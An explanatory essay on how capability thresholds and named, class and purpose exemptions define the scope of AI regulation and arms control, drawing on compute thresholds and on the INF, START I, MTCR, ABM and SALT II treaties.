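# Capability thresholds with named exemptions: defining which AI systems arms control and regulation cover

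## How a threshold and its exemptions define what a rule covers

A capability threshold is a value of some measured property, such as a missile's range or the computation used to train an AI model, above which a law or treaty applies. States have written thresholds into arms control agreements since the naval treaties of the 1920s, often with exemptions for particular items or kinds of item that the agreement would otherwise cover. Legislators and the drafters of proposed AI treaties now use thresholds and exemptions to define which AI systems their rules cover.

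The scope clause of a law or treaty defines what it covers, and the main argument for putting a number in that clause is clarity. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past agreements from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists a clear line between permitted and forbidden conduct among the conditions for success and argues that simple agreements work better than ambiguous ones. A page of exemptions makes a numerical threshold less simple, but drafters accept this because a number alone usually fits the rule's purpose badly.

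### The parts of a scope clause

Drafters begin with a property to measure and a cut-off on it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for instance, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They also need a counting rule, which settles how to attribute a measured value to an item. A missile flies further with a light warhead than with a heavy one, so two inspectors can reach different ranges for the same missile unless they assume the same load. Then come the exemptions, and finally the duty that falls on whoever builds or owns a covered item. Everything except the duty fits in one line:

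The rule covers *x* if and only if *m*(*x*) ≥ *T* and *x* ∉ *E*.

The rule covers a system *x* if *m*(*x*), the value that the counting rule assigns to it, is at or above the threshold *T* and *x* is not in *E*, the set of exempt systems. Some texts use "above" instead of "at or above", which makes a difference only for a system whose value equals *T*.

For AI the usual property is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some draft treaties also use FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed rather than the amount of work done. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second complete about 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The counting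 rule has to specify, among other things, whether later rounds of training on a finished model add to its total.

Exemptions can be defined by name, class or purpose. A named exemption applies to a specific model, site or item, identified by its designation. A class exemption applies to everything with stated features, such as warships under 600 tons. A purpose exemption depends on what a system is for, such as research or air defence.

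A notification regime requires people to report covered activities but leaves them free to carry on, while a control regime licenses, caps or forbids the activity. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration of frontier models (the most capable ones of their day), which is notification as long as developers only have to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which the activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or is monitored. Bans and licences are both control, while monitoring by itself is closer to notification. Some laws fall between notification and control. The EU's presumption brings a duty to report serious incidents but also, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), duties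 to assess and mitigate risks.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described rules as generalizations that people follow even where they give the wrong result. His example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) was a minimum driving age of sixteen, which keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road but lets irresponsible forty-year-olds drive. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not pose the risk it targets, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Schauer added that large categories are more prone to both errors than small ones.

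Reducing some errors can increase others. Suppose a country wants to regulate AI systems that could give an untrained person serious help in making a chemical weapon, and that ten systems exist. Four of them could give that help, but the legislature votes before anyone has done the thorough testing that would show this.

| System | Type | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Dangerous in the sense of the rule? |
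|---|---|---|---|
| A | Speech transcription | 1 | No |
| B | Image sorting | 3 | No |
| C | Small general assistant | 6 | Yes |
| D | Translation | 9 | No |
| E | Video generation | 12 | No |
| F | Chemistry model | 15 | Yes |
| G | Weather forecasting | 20 | No |
| H | General assistant | 35 | Yes |
| I | Weather forecasting | 60 | No |
| J | Large general assistant | 120 | Yes |

The next table gives the errors at five possible thresholds, with no exemptions and then with a class exemption for weather-forecasting models.

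| Threshold (10²⁴ FLOP) | Harmless systems covered | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered, with exemption | Dangerous systems missed, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 (D, E, G, I) | 0 | 2 (D, E) | 0 |
| 10 | 3 (E, G, I) | 1 (C) | 1 (E) | 1 (C) |
| 20 | 2 (G, I) | 2 (C, F) | 0 | 2 (C, F) |
| 30 | 1 (I) | 2 (C, F) | 0 | 2 (C, F) |
| 100 | 0 | 3 (C, F, H) | 0 | 3 (C, F, H) |

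Raising the threshold from 5 to 100 reduces the number of harmless systems covered from four to none, but increases the number of dangerous systems missed from none to three. No threshold avoids both errors, because a harmless weather model took ten times as much compute as the dangerous small assistant. A threshold can avoid both only if every dangerous system measures higher than every harmless one.

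At a threshold of 10, the exemption cuts the number of harmless systems covered from three to one, and the rule still misses only C. To get the same reduction by raising the threshold instead, the legislature would have to set it at 30, and the rule would then miss F as well.

Exemptions can also be too broad or too narrow. If the legislature exempted all models trained only on scientific data, it would exempt G and I, but possibly also the chemistry model F. Exempting only G and I by name would leave F covered, but it would not help the developer of next year's weather model. Coverage also depends on which training the rule counts. Suppose D's developer spent 2 more units on extra training after the main run. If the rule counts those units, D's total rises from 9 to 11, which puts it over a threshold of 10, even though the threshold and the model are the same either way.

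Exemptions can only remove systems from a rule's coverage. In the formula they are a second condition that a covered system has to pass, so they can't bring back C once the threshold has excluded it. Schauer noticed a related asymmetry in how officials apply rules. A restaurant that admits a guide dog despite a "No dogs allowed" sign seems to depart less from the rule than one that extends the sign to bears and pigs, though he warned that this impression depends on a view about which errors of official power are worse. A drafter who worries mostly about missing something dangerous therefore has reason to set the threshold low and write exemptions. In the example, a threshold of 5 with the weather exemption misses no dangerous systems and burdens two harmless ones.

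How low the threshold should be depends on the duty it triggers. If missing a dangerous system counts as 2 and burdening a harmless one counts as 1, the total without exemptions is 4 at a threshold of 5, 5 at a threshold of 30 and 6 at a threshold of 100, so the lowest threshold is best. That weighting might suit a duty to fill in a form. A ban burdens a harmless system far more heavily. If the weights are swapped, the totals become 8, 4 and 3, and the highest threshold is best. Draft AI treaties seem to reflect this reasoning. Three of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* set training compute thresholds for both a prohibition and lighter duties, and in all three the lighter duties begin at one hundredth of the compute at which the prohibition begins.

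### Proxies and how they fail

Regulators use training compute, which is harmless in itself, as a proxy for a property they care about but can't easily measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, calls it "misspecification" when a rule relies on a proxy that does not serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where a system trained to maximise a proxy for the real goal may do something its designers never wanted.

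Whether a proxy is good depends on the rule's purpose. The article uses a hypothetical rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, since many vehicles emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, since people can carry speakers in on foot. The same test applies to compute thresholds. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that a logistic regression, a statistical model simple enough to run on any laptop, can discriminate severely when a bank or an employer uses it. An anti-discrimination law with a compute threshold would miss such a model, but the same threshold could still suit a law about chemical weapons.

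According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers find compute thresholds desirable if regulators handle them well, others would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and a third group would use them only together with measures tied more closely to risk.

A proxy can also work when a rule is enacted and fail later. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that speed, and the government repeatedly raised the threshold, which reached 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the threshold no longer served the purpose of the controls, but it stayed in force until 2006. The Institute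 for Law and AI expects that more and more harmless projects will pass compute thresholds for AI as computation gets cheaper, while models below the thresholds will become more capable as training methods improve. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

An exemption can weaken a rule more than an outdated threshold does. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties as part of the price, and its drafters had digital tape recorders in mind. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which in practice excluded hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the player copied only from hard drives and so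 fell outside the Act. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate" the statute, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing the music through a computer.

The Rio's maker did not need to aim for the gap, but a duty gives other firms a reason to. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics for overseeing AI degrade when people optimise for them, and that replacing each one with a better metric does not fix the underlying problem. The Institute proposes more modest remedies: stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing it frequently, and letting an agency change the threshold quickly. It concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler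 and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition stays current, but a developer has to know what its competitors' systems can do to tell whether it is covered.

### Lists, purposes and open standards

The simplest alternative to a threshold is a closed list, which covers only the items it names. In the example above, a list of C, F, H and J would make no errors on the day it took effect. But the drafters would have to test all ten systems to write it, and it would not cover an eleventh, however dangerous, until the legislature amended it.

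A rule that defines technology by its purpose covers anything people build for that purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits distributing technology "primarily designed" to decrypt copyrighted works. Howard Coble, one of the congressmen behind it, described the target as "black boxes", physical devices with almost no lawful use. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that these boxes never appeared and pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the ban to computer code and even to hyperlinks, in tension with the constitutional protection of speech.

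Purpose is an even weaker guide for general-purpose AI. Nobody designed any of the ten systems to make chemical weapons, so a rule against systems designed to make them would cover none of the ten. Legislators can instead regulate what people do with a system. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions address an actor's use of a system nearly four times as often as the system's abilities. The drawback, they observe, is that enforcement begins only after harm occurs.

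The remaining alternative is an open standard, such as a duty not to release "dangerous systems", which a regulator or court applies case by case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more effort to create, because someone has to work out their content in advance. Standards take more effort to use, because each person has to guess how an adjudicator will later read them. People are therefore more likely to follow a rule they can easily apply to their own plans. A developer can estimate training compute before buying chips, but it cannot easily estimate whether a court will find the finished model dangerous. Open standards can still succeed; American antitrust law, for example, grew out of a statute that simply declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal.

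Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, stressed that how detailed a provision is and whether it is a rule are separate matters. A provision is a rule if its content exists before people act, so a threshold with forty exemptions is still a rule, only a more complex one. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, discusses Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule, along with an old maxim that a stated exception implies a general rule for everything else. Together, these imply that a closed list of exemptions will always omit some harmless system, and that readers will infer the rule covers it.

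The choice between a threshold and an open standard also allocates power, a theme of Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991). With a threshold, the people who wrote the law decide what it covers, while an open standard leaves that decision to officials and judges. States often have no court that both sides accept, so under an open standard each party decides for itself.

A presumption such as the EU's combines the two methods, since the number determines the classification unless someone shows that the result is wrong. *Beyond Training* recommends a similarly limited role for compute thresholds, as a first screen to select models for closer examination, with other rules covering what happens after training.

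## Range, payload and speed as thresholds in missile treaties

Range is a better proxy than most because a missile cannot directly threaten a city it cannot reach. But range varies with payload and trajectory, so much of the text of missile agreements consists of rules for determining it.

### Tested range and possible range in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty divided the missiles it banned into "shorter-range" missiles, with ranges from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and "intermediate-range" missiles, with ranges above 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union had eighteen months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which President Reagan sent to the Senate, explains why the treaty covered ranges as short as 500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-12 and SS-23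 could perform many of the same missions as the longer-range missiles, so a ban that covered only ranges above 1,000 kilometres would have left the Soviet Union with a partial substitute.

The treaty covered a missile only if it fell within the range limits, was ground-launched, and belonged to a type that one of the parties had tested or deployed as a weapon. It did not cover missiles built for ships or aircraft, whatever their range.

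The treaty listed existing missiles by type and set two range rules for all others. The range of a ballistic missile, which coasts unpowered for most of its flight, was the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. The range of a cruise missile, which flies under power like an aircraft, was the longest distance it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, with its path projected onto the Earth's surface from launch to impact. If a country developed one missile of each kind, both able to fly 700 kilometres, and never tested either beyond 450, the treaty would cover the cruise missile but not the ballistic one.

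The other side can observe a missile's tested range with radar and satellites. It can't observe a fuel tank this way, so the range of a cruise missile has to come from declarations or from estimates of fuel and engine performance. But a threshold based on tested range can miss some missiles, because a state could build one that flies farther than it ever demonstrates. In defending the treaty's ban on flight tests, the White House argued that the Soviet Union would likely be detected if it adequately tested a secretly built missile, and that without realistic tests it would be less confident that the missile worked. This reasoning partly addresses the problem of untested range, though it is weaker for a missile that its owner has already tested many times at shorter distances.

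Neither rule specified a payload. A new ballistic missile's range was judged by its longest test flight, whatever load the missile carried, so a single flight with a light load could put it over the threshold.

The list of existing types also settled a dispute that no measuring rule could have settled. It included the Soviet SS-23, or Oka, although *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), an article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, gives the missile's declared maximum range as 400 kilometres. The article adds that upgrades could have increased the range, and quotes an official who put it above 500. Once the treaty named the SS-23, its exact range no longer mattered. With *L* for the list of named types, the scope clause becomes:

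The rule covers *x* if *x* ∈ *L*, or if 500 ≤ *m*(*x*) ≤ 5,500 and *x* ∉ *E*.

Unlike an exemption, a list of systems covered by name can include one that the threshold missed, but only if the negotiators know about it when they sign.

The treaty's main exemption based on purpose covered any type of ground-launched ballistic missile developed and tested "solely to intercept and counter objects" away from the Earth's surface. According to the White House, this meant anti-satellite weapons, anti-ballistic missiles and air-defence missiles. Some such exemption was hard to avoid, because an interceptor that climbs high enough can also travel far, and a range limit alone would have covered defensive missiles that nobody meant to ban. But the exemption left some missiles with the forbidden range in service. The word "solely" limited this problem, because a single test against a target on the ground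 would have ended the exemption for the whole type. The other side had some chance of seeing such a test, but would have found it much harder to check what the designers originally intended.

The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it and withdrew (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

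### Whole types and standard loads in START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, known as START I, capped long-range nuclear forces instead of banning them. Its definitions annex, which the State Department published as *Terms and Their Definitions*, defines an intercontinental ballistic missile as a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. That was the INF Treaty's upper limit, so no range fell between the two agreements.

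Bombers were harder to define because a bomber can threaten distant targets either by flying to them or by releasing a missile that covers the remaining distance. The annex counts a bomber as a heavy bomber if its range exceeds 8,000 kilometres or if it is equipped to carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, meaning those with a range of more than 600 kilometres. Under the first criterion alone, a state could have put long-range missiles on medium bombers and kept those bombers outside the limits. The second criterion made coverage of an aircraft depend on the range of its weapons, so the parties had to define "long-range" separately.

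For air-launched cruise missiles, the negotiators used the INF method, which defines range as the maximum distance the missile can fly in its standard design mode before its fuel runs out. Their rule for aircraft was more detailed. A bomber's range is the distance it can fly without refuelling while carrying 7,500 kilograms of weapons, with full internal and external tanks. It must follow the flight profile that burns the least fuel per kilometre and land with no more than five per cent of its fuel left. Climb and descent count towards the distance. Without a standard load, each side could have picked the load that suited it. The disadvantage is that no air force needs to fly this exact mission, so the figure usually has to be calculated and the other side can't check it by observation.

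For that reason the annex adds a cruder measurement, integrated planform area, which is roughly the area of the aircraft's outline seen from above. Satellites can measure this area but not fuel consumption. A bomber with an area of more than 310 square metres counts as a heavy bomber even if its owner has not declared it as one. The owner can avoid this only by giving the treaty's joint commission information that satisfies the other party that the aircraft meets neither criterion. Exceeding the threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the owner, much as exceeding the compute threshold does in the EU's AI Act. A bomber of 300 square metres would still be a heavy bomber if its range exceeded 8,000 kilometres, but its owner would not have to prove otherwise.

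The definitions of bombers and of several kinds of missile contain the phrase "of a type, any one of which". If one bomber of a type meets either criterion, all bombers of that type are heavy bombers. The INF Treaty had similar type rules, and the White House explained that they let a party prove its case with one missile instead of every missile. If one aircraft in a fleet of 100 identical medium bombers were found to be equipped for long-range nuclear missiles, the other 99 would also count as heavy bombers. This discourages cheating in small numbers, but it also covers aircraft that lack the capability the rule is concerned with. States therefore have a reason to keep their variants visibly different, and the annex uses "distinguishable" for differences that the other side can observe from outside or during an inspection.

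A type rule also needs a rule for when a modified item becomes a new type. If small changes were enough, a state could escape old test results by altering a missile slightly and giving it a new name. For long-range ballistic missiles, the State Department annex therefore requires at least one of the following differences from every earlier type:

- a different number of stages, or a different type of propellant in any stage
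- a change of at least 10 per cent in launch weight
- a change of at least 10 per cent in the length of the missile without its front section, or of its first stage
- a change of at least 5 per cent in the diameter of the first stage
- an increase of at least 21 per cent in throw-weight (broadly, the load the missile can deliver), together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage

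Regulating missiles by type saves inspectors from measuring every missile, but it adds several thresholds. Anyone who regulates AI models by type must likewise decide whether a retrained model released under a new version number counts as a new type.

Even this carefully drafted text has small gaps. A nuclear cruise missile counts as long-range if its range is above 600 kilometres, and the category for a bomber's other nuclear weapons includes missiles with a range below 600 kilometres. A missile with a range of exactly 600 kilometres fits neither category.

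### The compromise over sea-launched cruise missiles

The 600-kilometre threshold was more contentious for missiles at sea. Through most of the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted START to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The United States refused, arguing that these weapons were not strategic and that nobody could verify a limit on them. *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the US government's commentary, says the two sides settled for parallel declarations outside the treaty, which bound them politically but not legally.

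The United States and the Soviet Union would each announce every year the maximum number of nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles it planned to deploy in each of the next five years, and neither would deploy more than 880. These commitments covered only missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. The two governments had swapped roles on the lower limit. The Soviet Union, which deployed many short-range types, wanted the cut-off at 600 kilometres and cited a protocol to an earlier treaty, SALT II. The United States wanted declarations to cover shorter-range missiles too, because a submarine near the American coast could use them against coastal targets. They agreed to exchange confidential annual figures for missiles with ranges between 300 and 600 kilometres, which would not count towards the 880.

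The result was two thresholds, with a lighter duty attached to the lower one. Several AI treaty proposals now use the same arrangement for training compute. For missiles, it gave the United States information about weapons that only the Soviet Union possessed, and it let the Soviet Union keep them out of both the public figures and the cap. But the cap was higher than any existing or planned American stock, it applied only to missiles aboard ships and submarines, and neither side could check the other's figures. Then, in September and October 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from their fleets, and the commentary predicted that both declarations would fall to zero.

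### Range with payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. It is an informal understanding about exports among 35 member states and has no legal force. Its strictest rules cover "Category I", which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are to show the greatest restraint in exporting these. They have more freedom with "Category II", which includes complete systems that can fly that far with a smaller payload.

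The payload threshold of half a tonne, roughly what the founders expected a simple nuclear warhead to weigh, makes the rule more precise. With range alone, a light surveillance drone would fall into the same category as a missile able to carry such a warhead. But range depends on payload, which complicates the rule. A rocket with a lighter load reaches a higher speed on the same fuel and so travels further.

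A simplified missile shows how much this matters. Suppose it weighs 1,000 kilograms empty, carries 2,000 kilograms of propellant, and expels its exhaust at 2,200 metres per second. If *p* is the payload in kilograms, the rocket equation gives its speed when the propellant runs out:

*v* = 2,200 × ln[(3,000 + *p*) / (1,000 + *p*)]

If we ignore air resistance, the pull of gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, a missile's greatest range is *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed at the end of the burn and *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

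| Payload (kg) | Speed at burnout (m/s) | Range (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,525 | 237 |
| 500 | 1,864 | 354 |
| 250 | 2,102 | 450 |

An exporter could advertise this missile as carrying a tonne for 237 kilometres, which is below the range threshold, or 250 kilograms for 450 kilometres, which is below the payload threshold. But the missile belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms well past 300 kilometres. A rule with two linked parameters has to cover any system that can reach both thresholds at once, whatever combination is advertised. The regime therefore tells members to take the trade-off between range and payload into account. This solves the problem in principle, but the exporting government needs to know the missile's design as well as its advertised performance. That government usually makes the assessment itself, even though its own industry wants the sale.

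The regime has never covered crewed aircraft, although many combat aircraft can carry far more than 500 kilograms much further than 300 kilometres. China at first objected that the regime was discriminatory, because Western governments sold advanced military aircraft while restricting the ballistic missiles that competed with them. Under its guidelines, the regime is not intended to impede national space programmes, but satellite launchers above the threshold remain in Category I. Their technology is almost identical to that of ballistic missiles, and the members judged that exempting them by purpose would leave too much missile technology uncontrolled.

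Large drones fit this scheme badly. They fall in Category I if they can carry half a tonne for 300 kilometres. The founders wrote this rule for missiles, but militaries use many large drones like crewed aircraft. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour more leniently, as if they belonged in Category II. This made it easier to sell aircraft such as the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, while faster systems such as cruise missiles stayed under the strict rules.

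The United States thus added speed as a third parameter on its own, without any change to the regime's text. Speed separated two kinds of machine that range and payload had grouped together, but a slow drone can still deliver a weapon of mass destruction. In 2025 the United States reinterpreted the regime again, treating large drones more like crewed aircraft. Because the regime is not a treaty and each member decides on its own exports, other members are also free to interpret the same numbers to suit their own manufacturers.

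### Three numbers for missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against strategic ballistic missiles, the long-range missiles each side could use to strike the other's homeland. Both could still build theatre missile defences, which counter shorter-range missiles, but they could not give these defences the capability to counter strategic missiles or test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty drew no exact line between the two kinds of defence.

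The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that in the 1990s the United States wanted advanced theatre defences that might have some theoretical capability against strategic missiles, and sought assurance that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would not limit them. Russia wanted limits on these systems because it feared that the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles. In September 1997 the two countries, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed two agreements that used three numerical limits to try to meet both aims.

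Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a land-, sea- or air-based theatre missile defence system complied with the relevant article of the ABM Treaty if, in tests, its interceptor's speed did not exceed 3 kilometres per second, its target's speed did not exceed 5 kilometres per second, and the target's range did not exceed 3,500 kilometres. A developer who met all three conditions did not have to argue about what the system could do against a strategic missile.

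The range and speed limits on the target overlap. A ballistic missile on the most economical path to a point 3,500 kilometres away reaches about 5 kilometres per second, and one on an intercontinental path reaches about 7. The limits differ mainly for missiles on unusually steep or shallow paths, which need more speed to cover the same distance. Without the speed limit, a state could have fired a target on such a path and tested its defences against something closer to a strategic warhead while staying within the permitted range.

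A speed threshold needs a frame of reference. The parties agreed to measure speed in coordinates that are centred on the Earth and rotate with it. The Earth's rotation carries a launch pad at the equator along at nearly 0.47 kilometres per second, about 15 per cent of the interceptor threshold, so in a non-rotating frame the same interceptor's speed would depend on where and in which direction it flew. The parties also agreed to count space-based interceptors as exceeding 3 kilometres per second, whatever their measured speed. If a party tested a missile "even once" against a ballistic target, the missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches, so the party could not fly it faster in another trial and claim that the trial did not count.

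The first agreement offered certainty for slower systems. According to State Department fact sheets collected in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997), the American Patriot PAC-3, THAAD and Navy Area systems complied with it, and it allowed them to use tracking data from satellites. Such data shows a limit of using interceptor speed as a proxy for capability. A defence that learns of an attack earlier can launch earlier and protect a larger area with the same interceptor, but none of the agreement's three numbers reflects this advantage.

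The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covered faster interceptors. It repeated the limits on targets and banned space-based interceptors, but staying within those limits did not guarantee compliance with the ABM Treaty. Each government still had to judge its own systems under the treaty's general wording. The negotiators had thus agreed on a compliance threshold only for slower systems, although the faster ones worried Russia most. The United States had already certified its Navy Theater-Wide system as compliant, though its interceptor would probably exceed 3 kilometres per second. According to the fact sheets in *Disarmament Diplomacy*, the new agreement would not alter that judgment.

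Russia did gain some information about the faster systems, because the parties agreed to exchange data on them and to give ten days' notice of tests against ballistic targets. Each party also stated that it had no plans to build theatre interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second on land or in the air, or 4.5 at sea. These figures described intentions and were not binding thresholds, so any party could change its plans without affecting the legal force of the agreement. Even the binding provisions could take effect only after all five states had ratified the package. That had not happened by 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

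## Exemptions by name, class and purpose in arms treaties

A rule that covers bombers or missile launchers usually also covers some aircraft that no longer carry weapons and some launchers that nobody uses. START I's negotiators dealt with many such cases in 38 "agreed statements", which form a legally binding annex to the treaty. Some interpret other clauses or prepare for future developments, while others exempt a particular aircraft, missile or site from a rule. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has put the annex online as *Agreed Statements*, together with the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*.

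### Aircraft, sites and missiles exempted by name

START I limited "former heavy bombers" as well as bombers in service. Former heavy bombers were reconnaissance, tanker and jamming aircraft that had a heavy bomber's airframe but no nuclear or air-to-surface weapons. Each side could have a combined total of at most 75 former heavy bombers, training bombers and heavy bombers equipped only for non-nuclear weapons.

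The Soviet Union had converted three bombers of the type known in the West as the Bison to carry oversized cargo for its space shuttle. They were no longer bombers, but they were not reconnaissance, tanker or jamming aircraft either, so it was unclear how to count them. In the Sixth Agreed Statement, the parties decided that the three aircraft did not meet the definition of a former heavy bomber and left them out of the totals. Because the same reasoning would have applied to any Bison the Soviet Union converted this way later, the parties added that all other Bisons count as former heavy bombers.

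The Twelfth Agreed Statement exempted 37 Tu-95RTs maritime reconnaissance aircraft and all Tu-142s, which hunted submarines or relayed naval communications. START already generally excluded bombers equipped only for operations at sea, but not those with a design "essentially identical" to that of a heavy bomber the treaty counted. According to the US commentary, the Tu-142 had essentially the same design as the Tu-95 heavy bomber, and the Tu-95RTs used a heavy bomber's airframe. The negotiators therefore had to exempt these aircraft by name.

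Under the statement, the listed aircraft "shall not be considered to be former heavy bombers", "notwithstanding the definition" of that term. "Notwithstanding" implies that the definition might well cover these aircraft and that the parties are exempting them anyway. If the negotiators had instead agreed that naval patrol aircraft fall outside the definition, they would have been interpreting it, and either side could have relied on that interpretation for other aircraft. In the scope formula, the statement adds aircraft to the exempt set *E* and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged. The US commentary concludes that any other aircraft with essentially the same design as the Tu-95 bomber is still a former heavy bomber, as the old maxim about stated exceptions implies.

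The two heads of delegation set more conditions on the Tu-95RTs exemption in *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991). The Soviet Union had to keep the 37 aircraft away from bases for heavy bombers and former heavy bombers. It had to provide photographs and exhibit one aircraft within 240 days of signature, and the United States could ask to see the other 36. The letters also list the features that identify a Tu-95RTs: no bomb bay, no external beams for carrying weapons, and extra radar housings under the fuselage and on its sides. If the Soviet Union built more, they would count as former heavy bombers.

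These conditions mattered because 37 aircraft would have used up almost half of the Soviet allowance of 75. The statement includes no number for the Tu-142, so it would also have exempted any that the Soviet Union built later. But it exempted both types only from the category of former heavy bombers. A Tu-142 equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles would still have met the treaty's definition of a heavy bomber.

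The 1979 SALT II treaty, which preceded START but never entered into force, had instead limited the exemption to Tu-142s "in their current configuration", according to the treaty text in the Federation of American Scientists archive. That configuration was for anti-submarine warfare. The Soviet Union could improve the aircraft for that task, but converting them to another would have put the exemption in doubt. The parties added that the exemption set no precedent for classifying other aircraft as heavy bombers.

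Negotiators also exempted sites by name. START required at least 100 kilometres between a training facility for intercontinental missiles and a test range, but the existing Soviet training facility at Plesetsk was too close to the test range there. The Fifteenth Agreed Statement let the facility stay, with at most 12 non-deployed mobile launchers. Without that limit, the Soviet Union could have concentrated launchers at the one training site where the distance rule did not apply. The Soviet Union could not re-establish the facility after eliminating it.

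The United States obtained a similar exemption for STARS, a research rocket built from two stages of old Polaris A-3 submarine missiles and a new third stage. A different number of stages is one of START's criteria for a new type of missile, so the Twenty-ninth Agreed Statement could treat STARS as something other than a Polaris. The statement classed the rocket as a research and development booster under the INF Treaty, and according to the US commentary, none of START's provisions applied to it. The same reasoning could have exempted other rockets assembled from old missile stages, but the statement covers only STARS.

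When a treaty exempts items by name, an inspector can usually tell whether an item is exempt, but the parties need a new agreement to exempt each new item.

### The Backfire bomber

SALT II defined existing heavy bombers by listing them, and the list included the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tu-95 and Bison. The negotiators left out the Tu-22M, a newer Soviet bomber known in the United States as the Backfire. Whether it belonged on the list depended mainly on its range, which American analysts disagreed about. The Space Review describes a years-long dispute between CIA analysts and military officials, who took a much more alarming view of the aircraft. Tupolev, its designer, claimed that early models had a radius of action of only 2,200 kilometres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M Backfire (Tupolev)*. A radius of action is the distance an aircraft can fly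 to a target and still return, so a one-way flight could go up to about twice as far. The bomber could also refuel in the air, as American intelligence had noticed in 1971.

The United States accepted Soviet assurances about the Backfire bomber instead of counting it. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a communication to the US Secretary of State in which the Soviet Union gave the bomber's radius as 2,200 kilometres. The Soviet Union promised not to enable the bomber to strike the United States, whether by extending this radius or by other means such as refuelling in the air, and not to increase the rate of production.

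On 16 June 1979, two days before SALT II was signed, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the Backfire bomber. He also confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the agreement on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have added 150 Backfires in five years without any of them counting towards the treaty's limits, nearly as many as the 156 heavy bombers it declared when it signed (Federation of American Scientists, 1979).

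The assurance on range was harder to check than the one on production, because a bomber can fly farther without modification if it carries more fuel or refuels in the air. Croker (2012), a study of the dispute, describes the Backfire as one of the most popular arguments among opponents of SALT II, though it does not rank it among the treaty's major issues. The opponents saw the exemption as evidence that the treaty left out a weapon that could reach American territory.

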